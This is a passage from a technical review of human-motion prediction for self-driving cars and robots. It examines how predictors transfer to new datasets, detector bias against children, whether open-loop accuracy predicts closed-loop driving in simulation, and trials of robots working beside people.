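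The other retrained version of TAMformer failed in the opposite way. When predicting four seconds ahead, it had an accuracy of 33% and an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines precision $q$ and recall $r$ as $2qr/(q+r)$. A program that predicted a crossing for everyone would have scored almost the same, 34% and 0.51. GLANCE-LT alone had a lower F1, 0.44, so F1 is no better a guide here than accuracy.

GLANCE-LT alone transferred best, with an AUC between 0.57 and 0.66 at every horizon from one to four seconds. This is weak evidence, because JAAD has only 59 test windows at four seconds, about 20 of them with a crossing. By a standard approximation, an AUC from so few windows has a margin of error of about ±0.15, so 0.63 might be luck. TrEP's fall from 0.83 to 0.47 is more than twice that margin and is very unlikely to be luck. Vinkestijn and You also used half of the JAAD windows to choose each model's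 threshold for predicting a crossing. This doesn't affect the AUC of a single model, but it inflates the accuracy and F1 scores, because a car entering a new city has no labelled windows to tune on.

Adding TrEP to GLANCE-LT raised its AUC at four seconds on PIE but lowered it on JAAD. A team choosing between the two versions by PIE score would have picked the one that transferred worse. The vision-language model may have transferred better because it had already learned from many kinds of images, but such training can't be enough by itself, since ViCross also started from such a model and failed.

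In *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*, Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022) tested eleven models on datasets they had not been trained on, using PIE and the two versions of JAAD. All of the models did worse when they were trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or the reverse, and some did worse than random guesses based only on how common crossings were. Models trained on the full version of JAAD did well on the smaller one, but the full version contains the smaller one's pedestrians.

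Gesnouin and colleagues also measured calibration. They sorted the predictions into groups $B_m$ by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy over all $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|.$$

Each method's prediction was the average from three models, one trained on each dataset. On the full version of JAAD, C3D and SPI-net had nearly the same AUC, 0.70 and 0.71, but C3D's confidence was off by 3 percentage points on average and SPI-net's by 22. A planner that brakes at a low predicted probability of crossing could use C3D much more safely than SPI-net.

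### Vehicles on unfamiliar roads

Forecasts for vehicles also get worse on new data. *CAMNet* (2025) trained networks on Argoverse 2 and tested them on movements reconstructed from the positions and speeds that connected vehicles broadcast. Without further training, the networks were less accurate than the constant velocity model. After some training on the new data, the paper's own network was more accurate than the constant velocity model, but its errors were still much larger than on Argoverse 2. The new routes were more complicated and some data were missing, so the change of place is only part of the explanation.

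*STEP* (2025) compared models on rounD, a set of recordings from roundabouts. Models trained only on Argoverse 2 did much worse there than models also trained on rounD. The ranking also changed, as FJMP was about as good as Wayformer on Argoverse 2 but much worse on the roundabouts. A team choosing a predictor for a town with many roundabouts would learn little from the Argoverse 2 leaderboard.

Other researchers alter recorded scenes, for example by making nearby road users behave aggressively, until a model fails. Navarro and colleagues caution that such a failure may come from movements no real driver would make. Testing on held-out real scenes avoids this problem but covers only recorded situations.

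### Unfamiliar people and kitchens

The EPIC-KITCHENS-100 score for unseen people can be used to compare entries, although it isn't comparable with the overall score. Wang and Xu's second-placed entry scored 30.9% on unseen people, and the fifth-placed entry scored 16.7%. They were 14 points apart on this measure but only 5 points apart overall. The overall scores therefore understated the difference between the two systems for a new user.

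In *Bringing Online Egocentric Action Recognition Into the Wild*, Goletto, Planamente and colleagues (2023) trained models on one of three kitchens and tested them either in the same kitchen or in one of the other two. The models had to recognise the current action, which should be easier than anticipating the next one.

| Model | Same kitchen | Different kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| TSM | 71.5% | 36.0% |
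| I3D | 67.3% | 43.9% |
| MoViNet-A0 | 62.2% | 39.3% |

TSM was the best of the three in a familiar kitchen and the worst in a new one. Goletto and colleagues suggest that performance drops more for models that rely on how a scene looks than for models that rely on movement, because surfaces and lighting change more between kitchens than the way people stir or cut. Training on a single kitchen probably exaggerates the drop. A home robot would normally learn from many kitchens, but its owner's kitchen would still be new to it.

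### Children, older people and wheelchair users

A machine can fail to predict someone's movements because it never detected the person. Crossing-prediction benchmarks mostly leave this failure out, since they give the model a box around each pedestrian. If the detector finds a share $d$ of crossers in time and the predictor flags a share $r$ of those, the car gets a warning for a share $d \times r$ of all crossers. Suppose the predictor flags 90% of detected crossers, whether adults or children, but the detector finds 95% of adults and only 80% of children in time. The car then gets a warning for about 86% of the adults who cross and 72% of the children.

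Studies have found fairly consistently that pedestrian detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, found this in all 24 of the top methods on a standard benchmark. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) tested eight newer detectors on four datasets. Their miss rate was 20.14% higher for children, a statistically significant difference in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset. The detectors in both studies were research programs working from camera images, so a car that also has laser scanners may do better.

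There is much less evidence on prediction. Vinkestijn and You, for example, give no separate scores for children, older people or wheelchair users. The nearest evidence on age comes from bicycle hire. In *Towards Inclusive Mobility Modeling*, Wang, He and Zhou (2026) trained a statistical model on riders of all ages, which overestimated the length of older riders' movements by 4.5% and the time they stayed in one place by 8.9%. A model trained only on older riders was more accurate on most measures. These were trips across a city, so the figures don't apply to forecasts of the next few seconds, but a model trained mostly on one group could misjudge another in the same way.

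Differences in walking speed could matter on a road. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s crosses a 3.5 m lane in 2.5 seconds, and one walking at 0.9 m/s needs 3.9 seconds. A predictor that used the faster speed for the slower walker would predict a clear lane 1.4 seconds too early. A car at 30 mph travels about 19 m in that time. The predictor can correct the mistake once the person is moving, but while they stand at the kerb it has no speed to measure and may have to rely on what was typical in its training data. Similarly, a model that uses leg movements to predict when someone is about to set off lacks that cue when the person uses a wheelchair.

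### New workers, collisions and noisy sensors

Some datasets for collaborative robots already keep the people used for testing out of the training data. *Adaptive Interaction Network for Human Motion Prediction During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Liu, Lin and Cui, 2026) used recordings of 20 people working with robot arms on assembly tasks. The model was trained on 14 people, validated on two and tested on the other four. Its predictions of joint positions one second ahead were off by 79 mm on average. This is a fair estimate for new workers of a similar kind. It doesn't show how much accuracy the model lost on new people, because there is no matching score for people it was trained on. Four people are also too few to represent workers of different build or habit.

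Liu and colleagues also tested their model on people moving around a four-legged robot, again with different people in the training and test sets. The error one second ahead averaged 100 mm. It was 76 mm when the person stopped and moved to the right to avoid the robot, but when the person walked into the robot it was 183 mm for sideways collisions and 209 mm for backwards ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model is weak on abrupt changes of movement. Accurate forecasts matter most just before a collision, so the average error is too optimistic a guide to safety.

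Sensors can also be worse in a factory than in a laboratory. When Bulanti and colleagues added random noise to their simulated reaching movements, the typical error in a predicted joint angle rose from 0.01 to 0.04 radians with clean data to between 0.2 and 0.3 radians. An error of 0.25 radians at the shoulder would shift the predicted position of a hand 60 cm away by about 15 cm.

The effect on predicting the target of a reach was mixed:

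| Starting point and possible targets | Clean data | With noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| Rest, to A, B or C | 95% | 66% |
| A, to B or C | 100% | 100% |
| B, to A or C | 89% | 50% |
| C, to A or B | 61% | 80% |

With two possible targets, 50% is chance accuracy. The rise in the last row is hard to explain and may be a quirk of training. Noise could also delay a correct answer. For reaches from A, the classifier that was given progressively more of the movement reached its best accuracy after 12% of the reach with clean data and 52% with noisy data. Bulanti and colleagues had included noisy movements in the training data, so the test doesn't show how the model performs when a sensor deteriorates in a way not covered in training, though it would probably perform worse.

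### Whether more varied training data closes the gap

An obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of people and places. For *DeepUrban* (2026), researchers added aerial traffic recordings to the nuScenes training data and tested on nuScenes. The ADE fell by up to 44%, and the predicted paths collided less often. Because the model had trained on nuScenes with or without the added recordings, the result shows that extra data from elsewhere can improve predictions in a familiar setting, but not that the model will work in an unfamiliar one.

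Variety in training data may matter more than quantity. *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026) argues this for driving models, although it uses a surprise score for new scenes rather than forecast error. Pre-training on varied data can also improve calibration. Gesnouin and colleagues compared two copies of the same video model, and the one pre-trained on a large collection of sports videos was much better calibrated on all three pedestrian datasets.

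Pooling datasets doesn't always help, though. Landry and Akhloufi (2026), in *TrajFusionNet+*, trained one crossing predictor on PIE and JAAD together. They had to leave out the car's speed, because JAAD doesn't give it in numbers. When the same model was trained on each dataset separately, also without speed, its F1 scores were 0.81 on PIE and 0.71 on the full version of JAAD. Training on both lowered these to 0.77 and 0.65. An older model trained on the pooled data predicted a crossing for every window in JAAD and was right 20% of the time. Perhaps the two datasets are too small and too different for a model to learn much from one that helps with the other.

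A little training on local data seems more dependable. In *STEP*, models trained on Argoverse 2 and then on a small part of rounD did about as well as models trained from scratch on rounD with far more computation. This helps a company that opens a service in a new city or installs a robot in a new factory. But somebody has to record the people there first, and until then the model's original score is a poor guide to how well it will work there.

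### The human driver in the recordings

Transfer tests are still open-loop, so nobody in them reacts to the machine. A pedestrian in the JAAD dataset, for example, may have crossed only because the human driver slowed down.

The recordings also contain the driver's own judgement. Predicting four seconds ahead on PIE, GLANCE-LT alone had an AUC of 0.78 with all seven cues, 0.75 with only the car's speed, and 0.70 with every cue except speed. The F1 of Landry and Akhloufi's model on PIE also fell, from 0.87 to 0.81, without the car's speed. Drivers slow down for red lights and for people they expect to step out, so the speed probably reflects part of the driver's prediction. In an automated vehicle, the planner sets the speed, partly from the forecast. If the system overlooks a pedestrian, the car doesn't slow down, and the predictor may then treat the steady speed as evidence that nobody is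 going to cross.

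## Driving simulation: does a more accurate predictor make a safer driver?

In a closed-loop driving simulator, the car acts on its own forecasts, so a forecast can bring about what it predicts. If the car slows down because it predicts that a waiting pedestrian will cross, its slowing may prompt the pedestrian to cross. An open-loop test, which compares forecasts with recorded traffic, would score the same forecast as wrong if the recorded driver kept going and the pedestrian waited.

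In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) named this problem the dynamics gap. It is the difference between how a scene unfolds in a recording and how it unfolds when a car drives using a particular predictor's forecasts. Errors can also build up, because each action changes the next observation, so a small mistake can carry the car into a position that leads to a larger one (*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners*, 2026).

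### Eight predictors in simulated traffic

Tran and colleagues compared eight predictors, from the constant velocity model to neural networks, in SUMMIT, a simulator that fills real street maps with pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles that respond to the car. They trained the learned predictors on scenes from the same simulator to rule out unfamiliar data as a cause of poor driving. They then ran each predictor in 50 scenarios with each of two planners. The simpler planner, RVO, treats every forecast as certain and plans only a short way ahead. DESPOT compares many possible futures and accounts for how other people may react to the car.

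The driving score was the average of safety, speed and smoothness. Safety was measured by how rarely the car came within a metre of someone, because DESPOT caused few collisions.

The predictors' driving scores correlated much more strongly with their average displacement error (ADE) during the simulated drives than with their ADE on recorded scenes, where the correlation was not significant. Tran and colleagues conclude that the dynamics gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch between prediction accuracy and driving performance with the RVO planner and 70.3% with the DESPOT planner.

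These percentages describe how far the correlation moved towards −1, the value it would have if driving always got worse in exact proportion to error. The published figures imply that the correlation moved from about 0 to −0.77 with RVO and from +0.65 to −0.51 with DESPOT. For DESPOT the calculation is

$$\frac{0.65-(-0.51)}{0.65-(-1)}=\frac{1.16}{1.65}=70.3\%.$$

With eight predictors, a correlation must be above about 0.71 or below about −0.71 to be statistically significant, and only the −0.77 is. The percentages also can't be attributed to the dynamics gap alone, because scoring the best of several forecasts on the recordings, without simulation, closed 70% of the mismatch for RVO. The dynamics gap is probably real, but eight predictors are too few to measure its size well.

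Slow prediction clearly made the driving worse. The DESPOT planner runs the predictor many times as it compares possible futures, so a slow predictor leaves it less time to find a good plan. The table shows driving scores for five of the predictors with DESPOT, first in real time and then with 30 times as much computing time.

| Predictor | Time per forecast | Score in real time | Score with 30 times as long |
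|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.001 s | 0.753 | 0.761 |
| Constant acceleration | 0.001 s | 0.739 | 0.779 |
| LSTM (neural network) | 0.010 s | 0.644 | 0.766 |
| HiVT (neural network) | 0.024 s | 0.616 | 0.753 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.224 s | 0.526 | 0.692 |

Even with the extra time, no neural network beat the constant acceleration model. This may be due to the simulator as much as the networks, since simple models should do well if the simulated road users move in simple ways.

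### Better forecasts or a better planner

In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment in nuPlan, a simulator built from over 1,300 hours of real driving. They chose 50 scenes, each 15 seconds long, in which the car and another road user were due to reach the same spot within three seconds of each other. The scenes included merges, lane changes, junctions and pedestrian crossings.

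They tested three neural networks (MTR, Wayformer and Autobot), a "mini" version of each with 50% to 86% fewer parameters, and simple predictors that ignore the road layout. They also tested a perfect predictor, which was given each road user's future movements from the recording. None of the networks had been trained on nuPlan.

Each predictor worked with two planners. The simpler one uses only the most probable forecast for each road user. The contingency planner prepares separate plans for different forecasts, but all the plans begin with the same movements. If the car ahead might change lanes, for example, one plan is to keep going and another is to brake, and the automated car need not commit to either until the other driver's actions become clearer.

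| Predictor | minADE, familiar data | minADE, simulated scenes | Crashes in 50, simpler planner | Crashes in 50, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect forecasts | 0 m | 0 m | 6 | 1 |
| MTR | 0.60 m | 0.94 m | 6 | 4 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 m | 0.98 m | 8 | 1 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 m | 0.87 m | 7 | 3 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 m | 0.88 m | 5 | 2 |
| Autobot | 0.60 m | 1.07 m | 7 | 4 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 m | 1.18 m | 7 | 2 |
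| Simple predictors | 2.2–3.9 m | 1.5–2.9 m | 9 | 2 |

Wayformer was the most accurate network, but its minADE rose from 0.50 m on familiar data to 0.87 m in the simulated scenes, which were the kind where forecasts mattered most for driving. Most of this rise came from the choice of scenes, because its minADE was only 0.57 m on nuPlan recordings in general.

MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR, but with the contingency planner it crashed in one of 50 scenes (2%), while MTR crashed in four (8%). If each of those five crashes had been equally likely to happen to either model, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance 37.5% of the time. Reliably detecting a difference between 2% and 8% would take about 200 scenes per model. With the simpler planner, MTR-Mini had more crashes than MTR, eight against six.

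Across the three networks, with the contingency planner, the full versions crashed 11 times in 150 runs and the mini versions five times. With the simpler planner, the full and mini versions crashed 20 times each. These totals give no evidence that the full versions were safer, and only weak evidence that they were more dangerous.

The evidence about the planners is much stronger. Every predictor had fewer crashes with the contingency planner, and the six networks' combined total fell from 40 crashes in 300 runs to 16. With the simpler planner, there were six crashes in 50 scenes (12%) even with perfect forecasts, so wrong predictions can't have caused them. The simpler planner balances distance from other road users against progress along the route, so it may accept a gap that is too small.

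Some of the improvement came from slower driving. Using MTR-Mini's forecasts, the car averaged 8.2 m/s with the contingency planner and 9.2 m/s with the simpler one. The contingency planner also gave a less smooth ride.

The road users in this experiment replayed recorded movements and did not react to the car. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this so that every predictor would be tested in the same traffic, which makes the comparison fair but leaves out the dynamics gap. Other drivers in real traffic might have braked and avoided some of the crashes, although the simulator counts only crashes it classifies as the car's fault. Replay can also hide a danger, because a pedestrian who would have stepped out when the car slowed down stays at the kerb.

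### Forecasts that flicker

Benchmarks usually ask for one forecast per scene, but a moving car makes a new one several times a second. Temporal consistency is the degree to which successive forecasts agree. Bouzidi and colleagues compare two forecasts of where a road user will be at the same future moment, made one step apart, and divide the distance between them by the road user's speed $v_t$:

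$$\text{TC}=\frac{\lVert \hat{y}_{t+N\mid t}-\hat{y}_{t+N\mid t+1}\rVert}{v_t}.$$

Here $\hat{y}_{t+N\mid t}$ is the forecast made at step $t$ for the position at step $t+N$. Lower values mean steadier forecasts.

Suppose a model gives a 51% chance that a van will wait at a junction and a 49% chance that it will pull out, and a tenth of a second later the two numbers swap. The probabilities have barely changed, but a planner that follows only the most probable forecast switches from driving on to braking, and may switch back a moment later. *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy* (2025) lists the likely effects as needless braking, sudden steering and misjudging what other drivers intend. A contingency planner is less affected because it already has a plan for both cases.

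The nuPlan results fit this account. Autobot's forecasts changed about twice as much from step to step as MTR's or Wayformer's, and the two versions of Autobot had the lowest driving scores with the simpler planner, about 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for the other networks. The difference was smaller with the contingency planner. However, Tran and colleagues found only a weak relationship between temporal consistency and driving with either of their planners. The nuPlan evidence also depends heavily on two versions of one network, which may have had other weaknesses. Temporal consistency probably matters for planners that follow a single forecast, but how much is still unclear.

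A predictor can also be too steady, because its forecast should change at once when someone steps off the kerb. *Mode Collapse Happens* (2025) looks at how two road users are predicted to pass each other, and counts a change in that prediction as a correction if it lasts and as inconsistent if it reverses at the next step.

### Checking accuracy against driving scores

*Measuring What Matters* (Da, Isele and colleagues, 2025) used far more data, 9,059 scenes. It ran three neural predictors with one planner and found that the car tended to drive worse in scenes where its forecasts were more accurate. The correlation between accuracy and driving score was between −0.34 and −0.42, depending on the predictor and the error measure.

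Accurate forecasts probably did not cause the bad driving. Accuracy had almost no correlation with collisions, and the negative result came mainly from slow progress and jerky movement. Stop-and-go traffic could explain why these coincided with accurate forecasts, since vehicles that barely move are easy to forecast to within a metre, but a car stuck among them is slow and keeps braking. A better test would compare different predictors in the same scene.

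Da and colleagues propose a score that rewards a wide spread of forecasts in dangerous scenes and accuracy in simple ones. The score correlated positively but weakly with driving performance for all three predictors, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.27.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for complete driving systems. The open-loop scores rate the path a system plans for its own car, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts of other people's behaviour. NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, scores a four-second planned path against replayed traffic on collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test on 220 short simulated routes with traffic that reacts to the car.

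| Open-loop measure | Systems compared | Rank correlation with Bench2Drive score |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | 7 | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 8 | 0.45 |
| Time to collision | 8 | 0.59 |
| Staying on the road | 8 | 0.71 |
| Progress along the route | 8 | 0.83 |
| NAVSIM's combined score | 8 | 0.90 |

A perfect result for the distance measure would be −1, since a smaller distance is better. The −0.36 is in the right direction, but with only seven systems the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.9 to +0.5. The 0.90 is much less uncertain, and it suggests that an open-loop test can rank systems well if it measures the right things. The figures for collisions and progress are too uncertain to show that progress is the better guide. All eight systems also scored between 97.8% and 99.5% on avoiding collisions, which left little difference to rank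 them by.

A high Bench2Drive score also does not necessarily mean safe driving. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each offence, and the penalty for hitting a pedestrian is 0.5. A car that finishes the route but hits one pedestrian therefore scores 50, the same as a car that hits nobody but gets stuck halfway. SafeDrive, the system with the best NAVSIM score for avoiding collisions, came fifth of the eight on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, although they also say their version of the score reports slow driving separately.

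### One family of models, trained at different scales

Researchers at Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, found much closer agreement between open-loop and closed-loop results in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025). They trained 84 versions of one kind of neural network, with between 0.9 million and 118 million parameters, on about 447,000 hours of driving. The computing power used for training varied more than a hundredfold.

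Their main open-loop measure was the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what road users actually did. If a pedestrian crosses and the model had given this a 2% chance, the loss is 3.9. If it had given a 40% chance, the loss is 0.9. The minADE could be the same in both cases. The loss fell with training compute $C$ roughly as

$$L(C)=aC^{b}+L_\infty,$$

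where $b$ is negative and $L_\infty$ is the part that more compute would not remove. Some of that remainder may be real uncertainty about what people will do.

To test the models' driving, Baniodeh and colleagues briefly trained them to follow a route and ran them in 30-second simulations. Every tenth of a second, the model generated 128 possible futures for the car, and the software chose one near the middle for the car to follow. This choice included an adjustable preference for progress, which the researchers set so that all the models were about equally assertive. Some of the surrounding road users repeated recorded movements, and others were controlled by learned models that could react.

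The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve to the loss. A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The published count combines all three, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from fewer collisions. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) also found, for one family of models, that training on more scenes reduced both open-loop errors and simulated collisions.

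Baniodeh and colleagues say their results conflict with earlier work, including that of Bouzidi and colleagues, because those studies compared models with different designs and training objectives. One of these differences can make a model more accurate while another makes it drive worse. This explains much of the conflict, but MTR and MTR-Mini share a design, and the smaller MTR-Mini still drove about as well as MTR.

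The size of the differences in forecast error probably explains the rest. MTR and MTR-Mini differed by only 4 cm in the simulated scenes, and driving with the contingency planner stayed about equally good until the error passed roughly 1.3 m. Fifty scenes are too few to show the effect of a few centimetres. Public leaderboards have the same problem, since less than 15 cm separated the top 100 entries on Argoverse 2 when Bouzidi and colleagues wrote. The Waymo models covered a far wider range of error. They also planned the car's path themselves, so there was no separate planner to discard useful forecasts.

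A company that greatly improves one model with more data and computing power can therefore reasonably expect better driving. But when two predictors differ in design, a prediction error a few centimetres smaller is not a good reason to expect safer driving, so a team choosing between them should test each with the planner that will use it.

### How lifelike the simulated people are

All closed-loop results depend on how the simulated road users behave. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls replayed recordings insufficient because the traffic in them does not react to the car. A model trained on replay can also learn the wrong behaviour. Yadav and Meisen (2026), in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, give the example of a car merging into traffic. A gap opened for the human driver in the recording, so the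 model can learn to wait for a gap that is certain to appear instead of negotiating for one.

Yadav and Meisen trained their model partly in a simulation where other road users reacted to the car. In tests against replayed traffic, this reduced collisions by up to 27.0% on one dataset and 79.5% on another. Because replayed traffic does not react, the result mainly shows that the car had learned to recover from its own errors.

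Simulated road users also need to react realistically. Many simulators use the Intelligent Driver Model, a set of rules that adjusts a vehicle's speed to the gap in front of it. Vehicles that follow these rules stay in the middle of their lane and may fail to give way at a junction. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaces them with vehicles controlled by a neural network trained on real traffic. The table gives driving scores out of 100 on the benchmark's hard scenes.

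| Who plans the path | Rule-based traffic | Learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Human driver (recorded path) | 68.8 | 85.9 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| Diffusion-Planner (learned) | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.3 | 73.4 |

PDM-Closed came first in the rule-based traffic and last in the learned traffic, although none of the planners had changed. By contrast, *MDG* (2025) reports that on a broader set of nuPlan scenes, switching from replayed to rule-based traffic lowered PDM-Closed's score only from 92.8 to 92.1. A benchmark with reactive traffic can therefore still test very little interaction.

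The learned traffic was more realistic by most of Peng and colleagues' measures. Its near misses were distributed more like those in real traffic, and the human driver's path scored much better in it, as expected for a path that was safe on the real road. But the learned planners and the learned traffic were both trained to imitate recorded human drivers, so the planners may have scored better partly because the traffic behaved like the drivers in their training data.

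The same problem is more serious for predictors, because a simulated pedestrian is itself a prediction of how people behave. If the recordings contain almost no children running into the road, the predictor will rarely forecast this and the simulated pedestrians will rarely do it, so the car can pass thousands of tests without meeting the case. Engineers can add such scenes by hand, but they then have to guess how the child would respond to the car. Peng and colleagues' realism measures cover only vehicles, so they don't help. To check a simulated pedestrian, engineers need data on how real people react to a machine that is acting on its forecasts of them.

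## Trials in which people and robots share a space

Trials with people can supply such data, because participants step aside, hurry or stop in response to the robot's movements. These trials are slow to run, so many have only 10 or 20 people. One recent trial with 80 directly tested whether a robot that forecasts people more accurately is better to work beside.

### Five ways of predicting people in one small room

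In *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026) put two people and a mobile robot in a 3.5 m by 3.5 m workspace. The people built towers from coloured blocks on six small tables, and the researchers placed the blocks so that both people had to keep crossing the room. The robot drove from table to table, supposedly to monitor progress. Half the participants did the task at the University of Michigan with a Stretch, a slim robot weighing 24.5 kg. The other half did it in Toulouse with a PR2, which is twice as wide and weighs 227 kg.

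Each pair did five trials of about three and a half minutes. The robot used the same controller throughout, and only the prediction method changed. The table gives each method's average displacement error (ADE) for forecasts reaching 4.8 seconds ahead.

| Method | What it assumes | ADE, Michigan | ADE, Toulouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prediction | Nothing; the robot ignores people | – | – |
| Static | People stay where they are | 1.44 m | 1.25 m |
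| Constant velocity | People keep their speed and direction | 1.15 m | 0.93 m |
| HST | A neural network trained on recorded pedestrians | 1.20 m | 1.09 m |
| CoHAN | People and robot share the work of avoiding each other | 1.51 m | 0.95 m |

These are large errors for a room 3.5 m wide. A person walking at an ordinary pace crosses it in about 2.5 seconds, so the 4.8 seconds being forecast often included a stop at a table or a change of direction. Constant velocity, the simple baseline that does so well on benchmarks, had a lower error than the learned model, HST, at both sites. HST was at a disadvantage, though, because Stratton and colleagues did not retrain it for the room and the controller used only its most likely forecast.

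Stratton and colleagues expected lower prediction error to bring higher productivity, lower workload and less discomfort. They measured productivity as goals reached per second, averaged over the person and the robot. At both sites, productivity was lower when the error was lower. Error was not significantly related to how demanding people found the work or how uncomfortable the robot made them. When the error was lower, people moved more smoothly at both sites, but their paths were more direct in Michigan and less direct in Toulouse.

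The robot reached more goals when it ignored people than when it used any of the four predictors. Teams also scored higher when the robot ignored people than when it used HST or CoHAN. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because a robot that never gives way reaches more of its own goals and so raises the team's average even if the people gain nothing. People were less comfortable around the robot when it ignored them than when it used HST. CoHAN, which was designed for cooperation, caused about as much discomfort as no prediction.

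Low error probably went with low productivity because of how people moved, not because accurate forecasts slow a team down. Someone who walks briskly finishes more towers but is harder to forecast, since an error in metres grows with speed, while someone stuck behind the robot is easy to forecast and gets nothing done. Stop-and-go traffic may have produced the same pattern in Da and colleagues' driving simulations. Comparing the methods with each other is more informative, and error was a poor guide to productivity in that comparison too. CoHAN's teams were more productive than those with the static forecast, although CoHAN had the highest error of all the methods in Michigan.

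### Equal errors with different consequences

Stratton and colleagues suggest that error was such a poor guide because two forecasts with the same ADE can differ greatly in speed and direction.

Suppose a person walking at 1 m/s is 2 m from the point where their path crosses a robot's. They will reach that point in 2 seconds, and the robot needs 2.5 seconds to clear it. One forecast puts the person's speed at 0.6 m/s and another puts it at 1.4 m/s. Both are wrong by 0.4 m after one second and 0.8 m after two, so they have the same average displacement error (ADE). But in the first forecast the person arrives after 3.3 seconds, so the robot drives on and blocks their way. In the second they arrive after 1.4 seconds, so the robot waits and the person walks past.

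To check this explanation, the researchers grouped the forecasts by ADE into 5 cm bands and measured each one's errors in speed and path directness. Both errors varied widely within a band, even where the ADE was low. The researchers expect this variation to shrink as ADE approaches zero, since a perfect forecast also gets the speed right. The trial therefore compared mediocre forecasts with worse ones, and a predictor with an average error of 20 cm might well have helped. Waymo's simulations, which covered a far wider range of forecast quality than most studies, did find that driving improved as forecasts got better.

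### Who gets out of the way

The trial also measured how much people and robots each did to avoid collisions. This measure, called responsibility, is positive when a person or robot changes course to avoid an impending collision, negative when they turn further into it, and zero when they keep going as they were or when no collision is impending.

| Site | Robot towards people | People towards robot |
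|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites the robot did significantly more than the people to stay out of the way. In Michigan people on average moved slightly further into the robot's way. They often ignored the small Stretch and reached around it for their blocks, and it sometimes got stuck beside a table that somebody needed. CoHAN plans on the assumption that people will also make room, which may be why its error was so much higher there than in Toulouse. Stratton and colleagues suspect that people in Toulouse gave way more because the PR2 is larger, but the two groups also differed in age and country, so the trial can't show whether size was the reason.

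One remedy for the freezing robot problem is to have the robot plan on the assumption that people will make room. Trautman's cooperative planner worked well in a university dining hall, but people who are trying to finish a task while a robot keeps getting in their way may treat it differently from diners on their way to a table. A planner that assumes cooperation should probably estimate how much each person is cooperating.

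People and robots each benefited when the other gave way. People walked faster when the robot took longer paths. In Toulouse, when the robot moved faster, people took less direct paths and felt more uncomfortable. A company that judges its robots only by deliveries per hour could therefore slow down its staff without noticing.

The results apply most clearly to people like those who took part. Of the 80 participants, 69 were under 30 and none was over 39, and on average they rated their experience with robots at about 3.5 out of 5. The robot got everyone's position from a motion-capture system, so it never failed to detect someone, whereas a robot relying on its own cameras might.

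The robot's speed matters even more. It was limited to 0.3 m/s, about a fifth of walking pace, and people can easily step around a robot that slow even if it ignores them. This probably explains much of why ignoring them worked so well. At 1.4 m/s the same robot would have about 22 times as much kinetic energy, and people would have far less time to move. The researchers did not measure injury risk, such as the force of a possible impact. The trial is good evidence against choosing a predictor for a slow robot by its ADE alone, but it does not justify letting a heavy or fast robot ignore people.

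### Robot arms that anticipate a worker

The evidence for robot arms is more favourable. An early trial, *Analyzing the Effects of Human-Aware Motion Planning* (Lasota and Shah, 2015), compared an arm that planned its movements around the person with one that always took the shortest path. With the adaptive arm, people finished the task 5.57% faster and the average distance between person and robot was 15.1% greater. The robot's idle time fell by 17.3% and the person's by 2.96%. People also said they felt safer and more comfortable. Because the other arm made no allowance for the person, the comparison shows the value of staying out of someone's way, but not whether doing so requires prediction.

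Huang and Mutlu (2016) isolated the effect of anticipation better in *Anticipatory Robot Control for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*. Participants ordered smoothies from a robot arm, choosing one fruit at a time from a menu of 12. In one condition, the arm waited for a spoken request. In the other, software used data from eye-tracking glasses to predict the next choice, and the arm began moving towards that fruit before the person spoke.

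| Arm | Time from request to grasp |
|---|---|
| Waits for the request | 8.80 s |
| Anticipates, all requests | 6.29 s |
| Anticipates, right fruit predicted | 5.40 s |
| Anticipates, wrong fruit predicted | 7.41 s |

Across 24 people, 55.8% of the system's 120 predictions were right. The same kind of predictor had been right 76% of the time on recordings of people ordering sandwiches, so accuracy was about a quarter lower on the new task with a live robot. The predictions still saved 2.5 seconds per fruit.

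Even wrong predictions saved time. Huang and Mutlu limited the delay a mistake could cause by moving the arm only part of the way before the request, and further when the software was more confident. The arm never grasped a fruit before the request. A wrong guess was also often the fruit next to the right one, so the arm was already close. Some correct predictions may have been partly self-fulfilling, since someone who sees the arm heading for the mango may decide to order mango.

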